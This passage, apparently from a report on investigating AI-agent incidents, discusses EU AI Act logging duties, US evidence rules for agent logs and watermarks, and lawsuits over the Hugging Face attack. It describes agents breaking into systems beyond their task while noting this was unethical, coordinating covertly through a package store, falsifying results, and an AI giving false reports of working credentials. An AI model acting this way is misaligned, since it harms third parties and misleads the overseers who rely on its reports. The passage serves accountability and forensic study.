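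The difficulty of the task also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into reasoning text and checking whether they changed what the model wrote next. If an error changes the answer, the model was using that part of the text; otherwise, it may have reached its answer some other way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning long after settling on an answer. It also points out that most earlier tests judged a whole response, so they can't show an investigator which sentence mattered.

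Some statements in reasoning text are useful even if they don't explain the agent's choice. If an agent quotes an unusual phrase from a private document, it almost certainly had access to that text. If it writes that a website is off limits and then attacks it, the model had at least processed the prohibition. In the GPT-Researcher case, Origin could not identify the file that contained the false information about Nvidia, but saved reasoning text might have named it. The analyst could then have opened the file to check, and replayed the task without it.

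## Legal duties to keep records and rules for using them in court

Much of the evidence in these cases survives only because a company chose to keep it. OpenAI stored its agents' transcripts, for example, but GPT-Researcher did not log the file names that would have identified the false document. The EU has passed a law that will require some companies to keep logs and report incidents. In the United States, rules of evidence determine whether a jury can see such records and hear what experts conclude from them.

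### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its logging duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts. Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
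- Article 26(6) requires the same of the operator, which the Act calls the "deployer".

The logs must help people notice risks, detect major changes to the system and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

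The Act does not list the fields an agent's log must contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that it prescribes none for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An operator might therefore comply with a log that omits the assembled context window.

Like Sardianos and colleagues, they warn that six months may be too short. When researchers described the posts on DseWiki in September 2026, a six-month log would no longer have included the suspicious November 2025 requests for Thai government data.

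ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, could supply some of the missing detail, but it was still a draft in 2025. Companies would not have to follow it even once it was finished. Under the Act, following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if the European Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

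None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Its preamble lists the late preparation of standards as one reason for the changes. Pustozerova and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

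Even then, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
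| Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and operators of high-risk systems | No |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally yes, but it may not bind anyone yet |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes |
| Mark generated content (Article 50) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Yes |

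Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This rule could be very useful to investigators, since an update to the model can make a replay impossible.

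Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether any provider has to report yet.

Article 55 imposes a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to comply and allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For comparison, OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

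### What the marking duty adds

Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user gave them.

The law requires the mark to show that the content is artificial, but not which model produced it or who requested it. A watermark made with the provider's own secret key, like Google's or Anthropic's, is therefore more useful to an investigator than the legal minimum. The EU's code of practice on marking is voluntary and lets providers restrict access to their text detectors.

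### Incidents outside these duties

The high-risk duties would probably not cover most of the incidents of 2026, even if all of those duties applied today. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. This exclusion probably covers the experimental agents that entered the Medicare portal and the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

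The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An escape from an isolated test hardly fits that definition. The agents on DseWiki come closer because their tasks required the live web, but they would still have to belong to a high-risk system.

The corrupted financial adviser would probably not count as high-risk either, because Annex III covers credit scoring but not investment advice. EU financial rules might require the firm to keep its communications with clients, but not necessarily the assistant's prompts and tool calls.

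Pustozerova and colleagues also note that Article 73 applies only when there is harm, not whenever someone compromises a system. EchoLeak, a flaw that could have exposed confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, would have qualified only if someone had used it to cause serious harm.

### Getting an agent's log into a US federal court

Suppose federal prosecutors want to use the advisory firm's log to prove that the assistant ordered the unauthorised transfer. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires them to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what they claim it is. An engineer from the firm could testify about how the software logs tool calls and why its records are accurate.

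Since 2017, the rules have allowed a written certificate to replace this testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which an examiner usually certifies by comparing the copy's hash with the original's. Prosecutors must give the defence notice and a chance to inspect the records and certificates.

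How hard a log is to authenticate depends on what prosecutors claim about it. They can easily show that a file is the log the firm's software stored, but showing that the log contains everything the assistant did is much harder. Even an exact copy of a SWE-agent log would lack the tool calls that the program had discarded, and some of the Hugging Face transcripts would still include results that the agents had falsified. A judge could admit these records as authentic and leave the jury to decide how far to believe them.

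The log's error rate is probably unknown, and the figures for SWE-agent would not apply to different software. The defence should therefore ask for access to the logging software and for the AI provider's copy of the same exchanges. It might need a subpoena for either, and the provider may already have deleted its copy.

The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, would apply to only part of a decision log. A client's message or a manager's approval is a person's statement and may need an exception to be admitted, such as the one for routine business records. Courts generally do not treat a machine's own output as hearsay. Under that approach, the rule would not exclude Claude's false reports of working credentials during the GTG-1002 attacks, and the other side would have to challenge their accuracy in some other way.

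### Defending a watermark score

A watermark score needs more explanation than a list of tool calls does. Suppose prosecutors in a fraud trial rely on Google's finding that a phishing email carries Gemini's watermark. They could call a Google engineer as their expert, or an outside statistician if Google provides access to the detector.

Under Rule 702, the prosecutors have to show that the expert's testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to this email. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several things for judges to consider:

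- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for using it
- whether specialists generally accept it

SynthID-Text does fairly well on testing and review because Google DeepMind published its design and experiments in a scientific journal. The error rate is a bigger problem, because no one has published one for Gemini emails and a p-value is not a measured error rate.

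Measuring very low error rates takes a lot of text. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 emails, Google would have to test about 30,000 unmarked emails without a false alarm, because $(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000}\approx0.05$. The emails would also have to resemble the disputed one in length and style.

The defence will want to check the detector, but Google has good reason to keep the key secret. A judge could order a test in which a defence expert submits a mixture of marked and unmarked emails, without saying which is which, and counts the detector's mistakes. The key would stay secret, although Google would still control the computer that produced the results. A protective order could allow a closer inspection and forbid the expert from sharing what they learn.

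If the judge admits the score, the expert should testify that the email carries the watermark, not that the defendant wrote it. The official notes to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 also advise forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty.

### Machine evidence without an expert

A prosecutor might try to avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. For example, a police officer could upload a picture to Google's public SynthID Detector and show the jury the result. Rule 901 would still require evidence that the result was authentic, but that is usually easier to satisfy than Rule 702.

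Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence of this kind, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary opened it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It was not in force in December 2026. The normal timetable includes Supreme Court approval and a period for Congress to object, so the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

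Some critics worry that the rule would encourage lawyers to present machine results without an expert, leaving nobody for the other side to question. It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to a plain list of an agent's tool calls, which involves little expert judgement. The rule would more clearly cover an AI system's conclusion, from reading 1,300 transcripts, about why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

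### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack. It alleges that OpenAI broke a California computer crime law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing someone to access them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

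The case is not known to have produced a ruling or a dispute over evidence. It is in a California state court, so the federal rules do not apply. California's own test for new scientific techniques requires general acceptance by specialists. A watermark detector might not pass that test, but LASST doesn't need one because OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own.

A California law in effect since January 2026 also bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make developers automatically liable, and OpenAI can still dispute whether its AI caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable.

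LASST may find it hardest to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The complaint cites reasoning text in which agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", but a court may not accept evidence about the agents as evidence of what the company knew. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The best evidence on that point would be records of what staff knew when they resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the package store.

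Much of the complaint relies on OpenAI's technical report and a report by Wijk and colleagues. LASST should find OpenAI's report easier to use than the other, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. To prove what Wijk and colleagues found, LASST might need their testimony or the transcripts.

LASST also has to prove that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. If the court doesn't accept this as an injury, the case could end before anyone examines the transcripts.

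California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on the public's behalf on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety and creating a "public nuisance". He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and cited its published reports as evidence of openness.

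Other officials' early action may have made some of the evidence safer. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) describes a letter from 15 state attorneys general, published in early August, that told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion. The letter is not a court order, but it would make it very hard for OpenAI to claim later that it had not expected legal action.

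### What incident reports leave out

Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents that involve AI agents. Most existing proposals cover AI systems in general, and the framework by Ezell and colleagues focuses on incidents without an attacker. With advice from 23 experts, Pustozerova's team listed what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list includes messages, tool calls, everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the source of any outside data, and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

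It also separates what a system's designers intended from what happened. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this distinction matters, even though the agents there were the attackers rather than the victims.

| | As designed | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Each agent had one task and one permitted flaw | Some agents took assignments from others |
| Tools | A package store supplied software | Agents also used it as a message board |
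| Links between agents | None | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |

A report based on the design documents alone would have described thousands of isolated agents and missed the organisation behind the attack.

The list also includes the identity an agent used for each tool call. In the adviser case, the assistant might have made the transfer with the client's permissions, an employee's, or its own. If it used the client's or an employee's, the question would be why it had them. If it used its own, the question would be why the firm had allowed it to move money.

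The list is based on expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether investigators who have all these items reach better conclusions. It also includes the authentication tokens an agent used. A token can work like a password, so a report containing a valid one could give its readers access to the system. A digest of the token would usually be enough to match it with other records.

### How much companies should disclose

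One argument for wider disclosure is that outsiders now have to investigate incidents without the company's records. The Wikimedia Foundation complained that investigating agents on its sites was difficult and laborious, and that the burden was falling on smaller organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). OpenAI could have answered some of Wikimedia's questions from its own records. Disclosure also lets outsiders correct a company's mistakes, as happened with the agents that tried to get past an Australian health institute's access controls.

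Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Reasoning text could help a competitor train its own model, and an assistant's transcripts may contain customers' private affairs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows what a report will contain could design an attack that leaves no trace in it. An attacker could also target a company to force it to reveal confidential information in the resulting report.

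Fear of lawsuits is a less respectable reason for secrecy, but it will probably influence what companies publish. OpenAI released a detailed report in August, and by the end of September LASST was using it in court. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest learning from EU aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory but removes names and protects people who report mistakes. That protection has exceptions, such as wilful misconduct. It is also mainly for individual staff, so it would not settle whether a company should be able to report an incident without risking a lawsuit.

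Pustozerova and colleagues also propose different levels of detail for the public, researchers who want to reproduce an incident, and courts. Public reports would use broad categories instead of a written account. This would help protect secrets, although an unusual combination of categories could still identify a company. It would also leave out the kind of detail that allowed volunteers to trace OpenAI's agents from one website to another. The case for secrecy is much weaker in court, where a judge can restrict the transcripts to the lawyers and their experts.
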